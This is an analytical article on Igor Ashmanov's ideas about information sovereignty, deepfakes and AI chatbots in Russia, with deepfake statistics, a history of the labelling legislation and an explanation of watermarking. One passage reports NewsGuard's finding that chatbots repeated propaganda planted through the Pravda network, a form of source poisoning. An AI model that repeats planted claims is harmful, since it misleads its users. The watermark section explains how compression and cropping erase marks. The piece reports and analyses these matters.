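# Igor Ashmanov on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Disinformation

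## Who Igor Ashmanov is and what he means by information sovereignty

Igor Ashmanov (born in Moscow in 1962) is a Russian software entrepreneur, head of the social-media monitoring company Kribrum and a member of the Russian president's Human Rights Council. He treats faked video, faked audio and machine-written text as weapons, and he has taken part in the Russian debate on how the law should handle them. His position is based on an older idea, information sovereignty, which means a state's ability to control the platforms, software and messages that reach its population.

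### Career

Ashmanov studied algebra at Moscow State University and began work in the artificial intelligence department of a Soviet computing centre, where he built a system that conversed in ordinary language. In 1987 he joined the team behind ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of its developers, including the team leader, left for the United States at the time of the 1991 coup attempt. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project, and in 1994 Microsoft chose ORFO for the Russian edition of Office. He later co-founded a company that made electronic dictionaries, and then ran software development at Rambler, an early Russian search engine and web portal.

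Ashmanov left Rambler in 2001 and founded Ashmanov & Partners, which opened up the Russian market for search engine optimisation, or making clients' pages rank higher in search results. Its subsidiaries include Kribrum and the AI company Nanosemantics. In much of his political writing, he assumes that what people find online is partly engineered, as he knows from selling search rankings.

Ashmanov's public political activity came later. In 2012 he became co-chair of the Great Fatherland Party. He has lectured on social networks and information warfare at the military academies of the General Staff and the Strategic Missile Troops, and has sat on several government working groups on the digital economy, including one on "Internet + sovereignty". In 2018 he was an official campaign representative for Vladimir Putin, and told a rally that Russia was a country at war and should not change its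 commander.

### The Human Rights Council

The Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights is an advisory body that Putin created in 2004 out of an earlier presidential commission. Valery Fadeyev, a magazine editor, has chaired it since 2019. Its members can raise cases with the president and propose changes to the law, but they cannot pass laws, give orders to ministries or overturn court rulings, so the Council's influence depends on the president.

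In the 2010s the members used that limited position to ask for the release of defendants in the Bolotnaya Square case, which followed mass protests in Moscow, and to criticise the law on "foreign agents". The journalist Andrey Pertsev reviewed the Council's December 2024 meeting with Putin in *Putin in Search of a Magic Wand*. He found that pro-government journalists and employees of pro-Kremlin organisations had replaced the human rights defenders, and that the state had since branded some former members foreign agents. Nobody at the meeting raised the subject of repression with the president. Pertsev concluded that the Council had become a lobbying platform for officials and interest groups.

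If he is right, Ashmanov's seat is little indication of his standing as a defender of rights. It does give him access, including a direct exchange with Putin in December 2025.

### Four terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not, such as a clip of a governor announcing an evacuation he never ordered. Synthetic content is a broader term for any text, image, audio or video that AI generated wholly or partly, whether or not it deceives, so it also includes a cartoon dragon from an image generator.

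Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false, with or without AI. In the DoppelGänger campaign, AI-generated articles imitated real Western news outlets. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* (Wallner, 2025) cites the campaign as a Russian operation. In an information war, one state or group uses media and networks to change what another's population believes and does. Wallner's example is the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary force, which outsourced its messaging in Africa to local activists, journalists and influencers.

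Ashmanov's own use of the last term is wider than this, as his argument shows.

### The argument for information sovereignty

Ashmanov set out the argument in 2013 at iForum, the largest internet conference in Ukraine. *Russia's Ashmanov doctrine*, a 2018 Euromaidan Press piece by the lawyer Marta Barandiy, summarises the talk and his interviews and articles. Barandiy, who founded the NGO Promote Ukraine, wrote as an opponent, so her quotations from him are better evidence of his views than her conclusions.

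He begins with the claim that foreign platforms and software carry foreign influence. He told the conference that foreign powers break a state's sovereignty first by spreading information and then by replacing one ideology with another. The information need not be false, so by this reasoning an accurate foreign news report can be an attack. According to Barandiy, Ashmanov regards freedom of speech itself as an American instrument of information war, because it lets foreign content into other countries' information space.

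Ashmanov is right that a country that relies on foreign companies is exposed to decisions made elsewhere. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Apple cut off most means of payment in Russia, YouTube stopped paying creators there, and Google blocked the YouTube channels of Russian state broadcasters. The evidence that such companies can also direct public opinion is much weaker. In *Conspiracy Theories and Sovereignization of Digital Platforms in Russia*, the media scholar Ilya Kiriya traces official talk of digital sovereignty back to conspiracy theories of the 1990s, such as the "Dulles plan", a supposed CIA scheme to destroy the Soviet Union through propaganda, which nobody has ever shown to exist. When Russians protested in large numbers in 2011 and 2012, the Kremlin blamed Washington, although Russian bloggers had by then built their own political conversation, independent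 of the mainstream media. Kiriya writes about Russian political discourse in general, but the same objection applies to Ashmanov, who counts as foreign influence a good deal that may be domestic disagreement on a foreign website.

He moves from influence to power, arguing that whoever controls the information channels can shape a population. His evidence is the *vbros* (literally a "throw-in"), a provocative story that someone plants in social media to stir up emotion or divert attention. In 2012 he used stories about the Patriarch of the Russian Orthodox Church to explain how such a story spreads differently from ordinary news, and how it can become news itself and affect how the audience sees the world. He also speaks of "mental viruses" and the erosion of memory.

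Reaching many people does not necessarily persuade them. By Ashmanov's own description, a *vbros* spreads at enormous speed, then fades and is soon forgotten. This explains how attention works, but it is a weak explanation of how convictions change. Wallner similarly argues that many of Russia's operations abroad are disorganised and short of resources, and that alarmed Western coverage may make them look more effective than they are. Russia's own history also gives Ashmanov's argument little support. Google still had more than half of the Russian search market in 2021, and Facebook and YouTube had also been open to Russians for years, yet the government had not lost its hold on the country. This is not a clean test, since foreign capital had almost no part in the main television channels, but it should lower one's estimate of what a platform can do by itself.

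Ashmanov concludes that a state must control its own information space or risk losing its independence altogether: "If you do not have informational sovereignty, you may lose ordinary sovereignty." He divides the task into an "information shield" and an "information sword". The shield consists of:

- national software and antivirus programs, and a high level of computerisation
- national search engines, social networks and payment systems
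- legislation
- a good image of the country at home and abroad, and a clear national ideology

The sword, meant for use on others, includes media aimed at foreign audiences, films and music that can undermine a foreign government's legitimacy, efforts to place the state's ideas in news, social networks and Wikipedia, and a hierarchy of ministries and "cyber troops" to run it all. He expected the internet to split into many sovereign internets, with small countries relying on large ones for protection because they could not build the whole apparatus themselves.

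The main objection is that the same control serves censorship, and the evidence for this is strong. A 2013 law allowed Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, to block websites without a court decision. According to Kiriya, the law was used first against sites said to promote drugs to young people, then against pirated films and music, and then against the opposition sites Grani.ru and Kasparov.ru. Roskomnadzor now blocks around 500,000 sites. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), published by the Warsaw think tank OSW, is harsher, arguing that the Kremlin wants a self-contained internet to cut Russians off from independent information, watch them more closely and stop the discontented from organising.

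This is consistent with Ashmanov's idea. Barandiy's list of Ashmanov's proposals includes penalties for "instigators of revolutions" and limits on content unfavourable to the government. If whoever controls the channels can shape a population, so can a state that takes them over. Ashmanov accepts this and wants the state to do it, with an ideology at the centre. His case therefore assumes, without argument, that what protects the government also protects the people it governs. A reader who rejects that assumption can accept everything he says about foreign platforms and still prefer independent courts, many owners and open competition to a national shield.

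Barandiy also sees a double standard, arguing that a doctrine that arms one state to undermine the sovereignty of others does not treat sovereignty as a value. Ashmanov has said that the laws against real-life abuses should also apply in the information sphere. That would answer the charge if those laws bound Russia too, but they would then probably rule out the offensive capabilities his doctrine calls for.

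It is uncertain how much of this the state took from him. According to Barandiy, Russian media call him the ideologist of the Information Security Doctrine that Russia adopted in 2016, and she sees his shield and sword throughout Russian policy. But the idea predates his public career. Kiriya, drawing on the scholar Johannes Thumfart, traces it to Cold War disputes over the international flow of news and to the founding documents of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which Russia and China belong. Similarities between a 2013 talk and later policy may mean only that Ashmanov and the officials drew on the same ideas.

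### Who profits

Kribrum sells social media monitoring and analysis. Its services are worth more to clients who believe, as Ashmanov tells the public, that hostile campaigns are under way and that someone must spot them early. His other interests also fit his public message. Several items on the shield, above all national software, are things that he or his wife, Natalya Kasperskaya, has spent a career making. Kasperskaya is president of the InfoWatch group and a co-founder of Kaspersky Lab. Ashmanov has also advised the government on the policies that create demand for these items.

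Because Ashmanov sells a remedy for the threat he describes, his estimates of the danger need support from someone who does not. He may still be right, and he may well have gone into the business because he believed in the threat.

The pattern extends beyond Ashmanov. Kiriya argues that Russian digital sovereignty is better understood as industrial policy in isolationist language. A 2019 law requires sellers to preinstall Russian software on phones and televisions, and its official note stated that it would protect Russian internet companies. In 2024, as Google withdrew its advertising business, Yandex's share of search reached 66.4 percent and its search revenue rose 30 percent. People close to Putin became the owners of VK, the largest Russian social network.

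### Blocking, VPNs and the race with the United States

In July 2026 the Russian news site Накануне.RU published *Ашманов* (2026), the second part of an interview with Igor Ashmanov about blocking, VPNs, AI, deepfakes and digitalisation. According to the headline, he thinks Russia will not catch up with the United States in the AI race and needs "asymmetric" action.

This is a striking concession from an advocate of national software, and it departs from the official line. The national strategy of 2019 promised Russia global leadership in AI by 2030. On 27 July, days after the interview, Putin's press secretary Dmitry Peskov told a youth forum that Russia was among the leaders in neural networks and would narrow the American lead (Lenta.ru, *В Кремле пообещали сократить отставание от США в одной сфере*, 2026). People in the industry hold views closer to Ashmanov's. Participants at an information-security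 conference in September agreed that Russia already trailed the United States and China and that a shortage of computing power would widen the gap (BFM.ru, *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*, 2026). Writing from outside the country, Kiselev goes further in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) and connects the failure with the concentration of political power in a small circle.

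If Ashmanov is right about the gap between Russian and foreign models, his shield is incomplete. Russians must either use foreign models, with whatever influence he thinks they carry, or make do with weaker domestic ones. "Asymmetric" could mean keeping the foreign systems out or putting the effort into the sword, and his 2013 theory would allow either.

Russia's attempts to block online services have gone badly so far. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, which hides its destination from the local filter. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, argues that erratic enforcement has left the authorities at risk of losing to the many Russians who have learned to get round the blocks. The crackdown has also done considerable harm. Meduza's *Telegram founder Pavel Durov says Russia’s internet crackdown has pushed digital sovereignty*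 (2026) describes mobile internet outages that reached Moscow and St Petersburg in the first half of the year, along with the slowing and sometimes blocking of Telegram. Durov complains that the crackdown has driven developers abroad and put digital sovereignty further out of reach, and he joked that the official responsible had earned an American medal. Telegram is his company and he wants it unblocked, but his objection also holds on Ashmanov's own terms, because a country that cannot keep its programmers will not have national software.

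### Other Russian voices on AI

Ashmanov's mixture of fear and ambition is common among people who fight Russia's information war at a lower level. For the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, Wallner and her co-authors studied what state-affiliated and state-aligned groups, including Wagner-linked channels and the hacker collective NoName057(16), wrote about AI online. Their study was qualitative and covered tactical and mid-level actors. They did not try to reconstruct the thinking of those who direct operations from the top.

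These channels boasted of AI as a tool of manipulation but also feared its use by the West. When a former director of the US National Security Agency joined OpenAI's board, many took it as proof that American intelligence could now exploit anything a user typed into the company's systems. They warned followers about Western deepfakes and advised them to rely mainly on state-approved media, which applies Ashmanov's idea of a shield to individual reading habits. They also shared his low opinion of Russia's position and complained about the limits of the domestic models GigaChat and YandexGPT. One channel advertised for "neural network artists" with experience in Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both foreign tools.

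## Deepfakes and generated text as weapons

Ashmanov set out his theory of information war in 2013, about four years before the word "deepfake" came into use. The theory does not depend on AI, because a planted story can be effective even if it is true or crudely forged. AI makes such stories faster and cheaper to produce, but that matters for his case only if it has made attacks more common and the attacks succeed.

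### The July 2026 interviews

The July 2026 Nakanune.RU interview in which Ashmanov gave up on catching the United States in AI also covers deepfakes. An incomplete search of Russian-language sources found no passage, there or elsewhere, in which he says who makes deepfakes, against whom, by what means and to what effect, though he may well have said it. For now, readers can only infer his view from the older theory. Under that theory, a foreign power would use deepfakes against the Russian population, and the damage would be a slow change in what people believe about their own country.

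Nakanune.RU published the first part of the interview, on personal data and fraud, two days earlier. According to its headline, Ashmanov thinks the authorities are wrong to use technical means against social problems. The site's summary adds that personal data leak on a huge scale and nobody is held responsible. The criticism of technical means is slightly at odds with his information shield, a good part of which is software.

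Fraud is a different danger from political influence. A criminal who clones a voice wants money or a password from one person and can use leaked data to choose the victim and the voice, while a propagandist wants to persuade many people and needs no data about any of them. In Russia, fraud first made the matter urgent. The Moscow Times' *Russia Targets Deepfakes Amid Surge in Phone Scams* (2024) connects the government's early plans for rules with "fake boss" scams, in which criminals pose as the victim's employer to get company information. By November 2026 the price of a deepfake for this purpose had fallen a hundredfold, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology site. The site tagged its article with the name of Smart Engines, a company that sells document-recognition software. This evidence doesn't show whether a fake video can change a country's politics, and counting the two kinds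 of incident together would overstate the political danger.

A fuller Russian account of AI as a political weapon comes from Roman Romachev, who directs an agency called R-Techno. He told Vesti (2026) on 5 December that one neural network can now write the texts and another can turn them into video, so an information war practically runs itself. He said that Ukrainian specialists in psychological operations already exploit this, using emotional clips to seize the news agenda. The mechanism is close to Ashmanov's *vbros*, with a machine in place of the person who plants the story, but this similarity does not show that Ashmanov shares Romachev's claims.

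### One answer for a child

Ashmanov's views on machine-written text are easier to establish. In May 2024 he took part in a discussion in St Petersburg on rights and freedoms in the digital age, which the business daily Kommersant reported. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* retold Kommersant's report in English. Both outlets now work from outside Russia.

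Valery Fadeyev, the chair of the Human Rights Council, began by complaining about two Russian voice assistants, Yandex's Alisa and VK's Marusya. They would not answer questions about whom Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in early 2022. He had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT, but it gave one side's opinion and then the other's. He called this vague but said it was still an answer.

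Alexander Kraynov, who runs AI development at Yandex, replied that on some subjects a mistake could lead to criminal prosecution. "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now," he said, explaining that a bad answer would most likely have resulted in a ban.

He had reason to worry. The Special Rapporteur on Russia reported to the United Nations (2025) that the authorities still use vague and overly broad laws for politically motivated prosecutions, including the laws on "fake news" and on "discrediting the armed forces". OVD-Info, the Russian group that published *Cracking Down on Freedom of Expression* (2025), has helped people prosecuted for anti-war statements since the full-scale invasion. An assistant that described the Bucha killings accurately could expose its maker to prosecution under the same laws. Avoiding sensitive questions was also risky. Earlier that month Dmitry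 Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera.

Ashmanov then countered Kraynov by pointing out that companies market these assistants as companions for children. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said. He took the same view of history, and thought teenagers should not get many points of view either.

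Fadeyev and Ashmanov sit on the same Council and criticised the same products, but they asked for different things. Fadeyev praised ChatGPT for setting out two opinions, while Ashmanov did not want a child to hear both. Their positions may be closer than they seem, since Fadeyev also called the matter one of the nation's attitude to its history, which presumably means a single shared attitude.

Ashmanov's position has considerable merit. A seven-year-old cannot weigh rival accounts of a massacre. Schools teach young children settled answers first and controversies later, and a talking toy or speaker gives a child no sources to check. The two-sided answer on Bucha is bad because the evidence for the killings is extensive, and an assistant that treats a denial as equally credible makes a documented event look like a matter of opinion.

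Two-sided answers are not always neutral either. In *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, Baisha and Trofimov (2026) examine how ChatGPT represents the war and warn that a model trained on Western media may reproduce a Western view of world events. Outsiders can also tamper with a chatbot's source material. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* reports an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites. The chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of cases. The network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers through many seemingly independent sites, and NewsGuard traced 207 false claims to it. So the "other source" that an assistant quotes to a child may have been planted. This example is awkward for Ashmanov because the network planted its claims on Russia's behalf.

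The problem with his position is who picks the answer. In the remarks that the two outlets quote, he did not say which account of Bucha a child should hear. Under the laws that Kraynov feared, however, a Russian company can safely give only the official account, that the massacre was staged. Giving children a single answer would then replace a half-true reply with a false one and remove the clue that other people disagree. Extending the rule to teenagers is even harder to defend, because a boy of seventeen is a year away from voting and conscription and will need practice in judging rival claims. An assistant could simplify its replies for small children, or refer them to a parent, without limiting them to one answer.

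In this exchange, Ashmanov objected to the number of viewpoints in a sentence such as "Ukraine says this and Russia says that." Such a sentence is not disinformation, since both governments do say those things. His complaint suggests that he opposes more than false content, though the inference is limited because he does not use the word "disinformation" in the quoted remarks. It is consistent with what he said in 2013, when he counted true information from abroad as a possible attack on sovereignty. If he applies that idea to AI, then in his view a chatbot can do harm without inventing anything, and no test for fakes would satisfy him.

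### How many deepfakes there are

The best-documented Russian figures come from Dialog Regions, a non-profit that runs a fact-checking project and works closely with the authorities. In a 2026 slide deck on its work against generated content, it gave quarterly numbers for deepfakes and yearly totals for all fakes on the Russian internet.

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Deepfakes, whole year | All fakes |
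|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 12 million |
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 46 | 29 | 84 | 7.4 million |
| 2025 | 68 | 93 | 178 | 288 | 627 | 8 million |

The number of deepfakes rose 26-fold in two years, and the last quarter of 2025 produced more than twice as many as 2023 and 2024 combined. Over the same two years, the total number of fakes fell by a third. The two series probably count different things, distinct videos in one case and every copy of a false story in the other, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Still, deepfakes have multiplied while fakes overall have not, and most fakes evidently do not involve deepfakes.

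How far one can trust the curve depends on how Dialog Regions finds fakes, which Sergei Nazarenko describes in a lecture for Moscow State University. The fact-checkers monitor the internet by hand and with software, take queries through a chatbot, and receive reports from government bodies. They then check the material using open sources, partner organisations, or the same government bodies. The count therefore depends on how hard people look and what officials choose to report, and it will rise if monitoring improves, even if nobody makes more fake videos. Officials also help decide whether a recording is genuine, including recordings they dislike. Dialog Regions uses these numbers to justify its own work.

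The more recent figure comes from Izvestia (2026), a pro-government newspaper whose website runs on money from the digital ministry. It reported on 16 October that the number of unique deepfakes identified had reached about 900 by September, under a headline about tenfold growth in two and a half years. If the 900 were all identified in 2026, growth has continued at a fast pace. If the figure is a running total, and comparable with the one from Dialog Regions, only about 165 are new in 2026, because the earlier three years add up to 735, and that would be a sharp slowdown.

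The newspaper's page credits the data to VisionLabs, a Russian computer-vision company that sells automated checking. *Профессиональная проверка фактов vs автоматизированные решения*, a set of VisionLabs slides by Tatyana Deshkina, defines a deepfake broadly, as any content generated by a neural network. Even an AI-generated cartoon dragon would count. If VisionLabs used this definition for its data, its figure includes a lot of synthetic content that deceives nobody.

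Scholars also disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Svetlana Shomova (2025), a political scientist at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, tracked political deepfakes for three years for *Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…*, titled after a Pushkin line about being easily deceived. Some of the researchers she reviews define a deepfake by the technology and others by the intention to mislead. She defines it mainly by the technology, so she includes political clips that are openly artificial. She also repeats a figure from Kommersant that 89 percent of Russian-language deepfakes in 2025 concerned politics, the security forces or state security. The figure is only weak support for Ashmanov's emphasis on politics over fraud, because the Kommersant article dates from 7 April 2025 and can cover little more than the first quarter, when Dialog Regions found 68 deepfakes.

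### Whether people believe them

The number of videos does not measure their effect. The evidence on recognition, at least, supports those who are alarmed. In 2025 MWS AI, part of the Russian telecoms group MTS, showed 1,600 adults ten photographs, four of them generated. More than 60 percent could not tell the fakes from the real pictures, and 81 percent took one of the fakes for genuine, according to the banking magazine *Bankovskoye Obozreniye* (2026). But participants saw the pictures without a caption, a source or any reason to care, and much of how people judge pictures in ordinary life depends on these.

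For *How easy it is to manipulate us*, apparently written in 2024, journalists at the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty.org.ua studied behaviour outside a test by downloading more than 10,000 comments on four popular TikTok videos and sorting them by hand. The videos came from a comedy channel that put the faces of the politicians Oleh Liashko and Yuriy Lutsenko on soldiers at the front. The face swaps were crude. The eyes hardly moved, the mask rarely blinked and sometimes slid off the head, and the body was often the wrong size.

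At least 20 percent of the commenters believed the videos were real and thanked the politicians or wished them a guardian angel. Another 4 percent left brief praise that could have been for the joke. About 23 percent recognized the fake. A further 12 percent were suspicious, complaining that the trench looked staged, that Bakhmut has no sand, or that the soldier's hands were too clean, but did not notice that the face was false. The remaining 41 percent of comments could not be classified. In total, about a third of the commenters failed to spot the deepfake.

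These percentages cover only people who commented, who may be more credulous or more sarcastic than viewers who don't comment. The journalist suspected that every second long message of thanks was trolling, but thought it unlikely that four videos had drawn 2,000 trolls. Even so, the study shows that a poor fake can pass as real to many people when they would like its message to be true, though not that it changed anyone's mind about Liashko or the war.

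Deepfakes can also do damage when nobody believes them, by giving people an excuse to dismiss real footage. Texty's journalists cite British and Irish researchers who collected about 5,000 tweets from 2022 about fakes in the war and found that most were accusations of fakery. Just before the State Duma vote of September 2026, Ella Pamfilova, Russia's chief election official, warned that deepfakes might replace what was really happening during live broadcasts, as Vedomosti (2026) reported. That could happen, but her warning could also lead voters to dismiss a genuine video of ballot stuffing.

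### Russia as target and as user

Russians are among the targets. Izvestia wrote of recent cases involving regional governors, and in August 2026 Margarita Simonyan, the editor of the state broadcaster RT, complained that Ukrainian media were spreading a new deepfake of her. She called it embarrassingly poor, according to RT (2026), which is not a neutral source on the subject.

Deepfakes have also been used against Ukraine. In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to NewsGuard research summarised in gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The view count does not show how many viewers were persuaded or how many were Ukrainian.

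On 16 March 2022, in the first month of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, pro-Russian hackers put a clumsy deepfake of President Zelenskyy on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to say he had resigned and fled Kyiv. DFRLab, an American research group that studies online influence operations, includes the case in *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). Its *Digital occupation* (2025) describes pro-Russian bots that later commented on Telegram channels in occupied Ukraine. Their oddly assembled, overly formal phrases suggest machine-generated text. Readers there have little access to Ukrainian media, so the bots face less competition than they would elsewhere.

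Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation has counted 191 Russian operations using AI-generated content since the start of 2025, according to Taran, the head of a Ukrainian drone-operator school. The Centre belongs to a government at war and has as much interest in reporting a high number as Dialog Regions does. The 191 operations also can't be compared directly with the 627 videos, because an operation and a video are different units.

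Some Russian deepfakes are meant for Russians. GDELT Project's *A Deepfake First* records that the television programme *PolitUkladchik* "interviewed" artificial versions of Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen in fluent Russian, with an on-screen notice that AI had made the interview possible. A week later the programme "interviewed" Emmanuel Macron and Boris Johnson with no on-screen warning and a single mention of AI at the start, according to GDELT Project's *Russian Television "Interviews" Deepfake Macron & Boris*. In June 2026 the singer Shaman released a video in which deepfakes of "foreign agents" sing together for Russia. Euronews (2026) notes that it carried a disclaimer. A labelled parody like this is not disinformation, but it still uses people's faces for a cause they oppose.

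The same incomplete search found no comment by Ashmanov on any of these Russian deepfakes. His theory allows for them, since the "information sword" is meant to undermine foreign governments, although he did not list forged video among its parts. But he has also said that the laws against real-life abuses should apply to information. By that standard, impersonating a president to make his army surrender would seem to be illegal, whichever side does it.

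## Labelling and liability for generated content

### The exchange with Putin

On 9 December 2025, at a meeting of the Human Rights Council, Ashmanov told Vladimir Putin that AI regulation was still lacking. Putin called the subject important and very difficult, and said it was becoming evident even to outsiders that "something should be done, but no one knows exactly what to do". According to TASS's *AI is double-edged sword*, Putin said Russians would lose everything they care about if they did without big data and similar tools, but also if they used them thoughtlessly.

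The state news agency TASS summarises Ashmanov's remarks in a single clause. Three searches did not find the Kremlin transcript, so his exact request remains unknown. No instruction from Putin to the government afterwards has been found either. The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia’s Human Rights Council* (2025) notes that the Council is only a consultative body, so Putin did not have to give one.

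Ashmanov was right that Russia had no AI law in December 2025, although two bills on labelling had reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, by mid-November. He could have endorsed them in front of the president, but TASS does not report that he did.

An incomplete search of Russian-language sources also found no statement in which Ashmanov backs labels, watermarks, a ban on machines posing as people, or liability for those who develop, own or use AI systems. He may have made one, perhaps in the July 2026 interview with Nakanune.RU. The proposals below come from other people, and his remark that regulation is lacking does not show which of them, if any, he supports.

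### The proposals and their fate

| Proposal | Main rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills 1069302-8 and 1069331-8, November 2025 | Labels on AI-made or AI-altered video, and penalties for omitting them | A Duma committee recommended rejecting mandatory labelling in April 2026; any final vote is unconfirmed |
| Digital ministry's draft AI law, March 2026 | Compulsory labelling, duties for everyone from developer to user, liability for deepfakes | Became law in July 2026 without compulsory labelling or detailed liability |
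| Amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code, August 2026 | Users must label AI-made images, audio and video | In draft in August; outcome unconfirmed |
| Bill on deepfakes as an aggravating factor | Heavier sentences for crimes committed with a deepfake | Stage unconfirmed |
| Marking human-made work | A mark for human work in place of one for AI work | A suggestion; no bill known |

According to a summary by the law firm KKMP, the first of the two November 2025 bills would amend the law on information to require a label on video created or altered with AI. The second would add an administrative penalty for leaving the label off. On 14 November the responsible committee decided to send the labelling bill to the Duma's Council, which sets the chamber's agenda.

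The labelling bill is both too narrow and too broad. It covers only video, so it would not apply to a cloned voice on the telephone, which "fake boss" scams often depend on. But "altered with AI" could include a holiday video whose owner used a neural network to remove wind noise.

Anton Gorelkin, a senior member of the Duma's information policy committee, objected to mandatory labelling along these lines, arguing that most of the internet would need labels and that fraudsters would ignore them. The exact date and wording of his remarks are unconfirmed. Better drafting could solve the first problem, since a duty limited to realistic images of real people would exempt the holiday film and leave a manageable number of videos to label. Fraudsters would still ignore the rule, because people already committing fraud will not be deterred by a smaller offence.

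Gorelkin proposes marking human-made work instead. RIA Novosti (2026) reported on 9 June that a company executive named Ablets had made the same suggestion. The approach is appealing because honest authors want the mark, whereas no deceiver wants an AI label. However, a fraudster could easily copy a plain badge reading "made by a human", so somebody would have to verify it. Human-made work is also hard to define, because a journalist who writes an article and lets a chatbot correct the grammar may or may not have made it alone.

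### From the ministry's draft to the law

The digital ministry's draft law was much more ambitious. The law firm BGP Litigation's guide, *Закон об ИИ в России*, dates the draft's publication to 18 March 2026 and describes it as covering the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems. The draft included content labelling and liability for deepfakes, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026), and the ministry planned to bring it into force in September 2027.

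On liability, the draft distinguished between model developers, system operators, service owners and users, each with their own duties. According to KKMP, a firm that uses someone else's model through a programming interface, or adds its own filters, prompts or interface to that model, is an operator. If it lets outside customers use the result, it is also a service owner. A bank with a chatbot built on another company's model would therefore have the duties of both an operator and a service owner, while the model's developer would have separate duties.

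Dividing liability among the developer, the service owner and the user matters because all three can contribute to a harmful video. The developer may have released a model that readily imitates politicians, the service owner may have removed its safeguards, and the user typed the request. Holding the developer liable encourages safer design but can punish it for abuses it could not foresee. Holding the user liable puts the blame on the person who chose to deceive, but it achieves little if nobody can find that person.

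The Duma never settled the matter. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that by 22 June the text no longer required labels, and that its sponsors had left responsibility for the output of neural networks, copyright and several other disputes to later subordinate acts. The law firm Denuo describes the change on labelling as "from an obligation to an option". Pepeliaev Group (2026), another law firm, found that the adopted version had dropped the detailed allocation of liability and covered only large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built, instead of the entire AI market.

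Putin signed the law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), from the Association of European Businesses, notes that it is not comprehensive. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), the models it covers must have at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and must handle a large number of intellectual tasks at a human level. A program that only swaps faces or clones voices does one task and may be much smaller, so many of the tools best suited to deepfakes probably fall outside the law's rules on models.

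Social networks, media outlets, marketplaces and other sites with a daily audience above 500,000 must let users mark content as AI-generated, but users do not have to mark it, Meduza (2026) reported. The rule takes effect on 1 March 2027, according to Lidings' *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*. Platforms do not have to look for unmarked AI content, Ekaterina Dashevskaya, a media specialist, told Izvestia on 1 August. Experts told BFM.ru in July that the option might encourage self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud.

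In August there was another attempt to make labels compulsory. A working group of the presidential council on civil legislation, led by the Duma deputy Pavel Krasheninnikov, drafted amendments that would require users to label AI-made images, audio and video in a format set by the state. CNews, citing Vedomosti, noted that the draft contained no penalty for omitting the label and that experts doubted the measure would work against deepfakes. A digital ministry working group was due to discuss the amendments on 19 August.

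The matter was evidently still unresolved on 24 November, when the Communist deputy Alexander Ivachev told Life.ru (2026) that labels on AI-made photographs and video should be compulsory. The site illustrated the interview with a picture its editors had made in ChatGPT, and disclosed this in the caption. A voluntary label is easy for an honest publisher to add. Life.ru, a Russian news site with funding from the digital ministry, also seems to still use an American model for its pictures.

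### How watermarks work and fail

A visible label works only if the viewer notices it and nobody crops it out. A watermark is meant to be more durable. In a lecture on labelling and deepfakes, given in Seoul on 19 November 2025, Yuri Markin of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming traced the word to thirteenth-century Italy, where papermakers pressed a pattern into the sheet that showed when someone held it to the light. With a digital watermark, software reveals the pattern.

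One simple method uses a secret random pattern of plus and minus ones, with one entry for each pixel. The generator makes a pixel brighter where the pattern has a plus and darker where it has a minus, by one level on a scale of 255, which is too little to see. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the matching entry in the pattern, and averages the results. This average is close to one in a marked picture and close to zero in an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out.

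The method works because a picture has many pixels. If brightness typically varies by σ levels and the picture has n pixels, chance alone moves the mean by about σ/√n. With σ at 50 and a million pixels, that is 50/1,000, or 0.05. A watermark with a mean of one is twenty times larger, and chance would practically never produce a mean that large.

Messaging apps can erase the mark when they compress video, because compression discards fine detail, including the faint pattern. If it removes 95 percent of the pattern, the mean falls to 0.05 and the detector can no longer distinguish the mark from chance. Cropping the picture or filming a screen with a phone shifts the pixels out of line with the pattern, so the pluses and minuses cancel again unless the detector can realign them. Engineers can strengthen the pattern or spread it over coarser features that survive compression, but a stronger pattern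 is easier to see.

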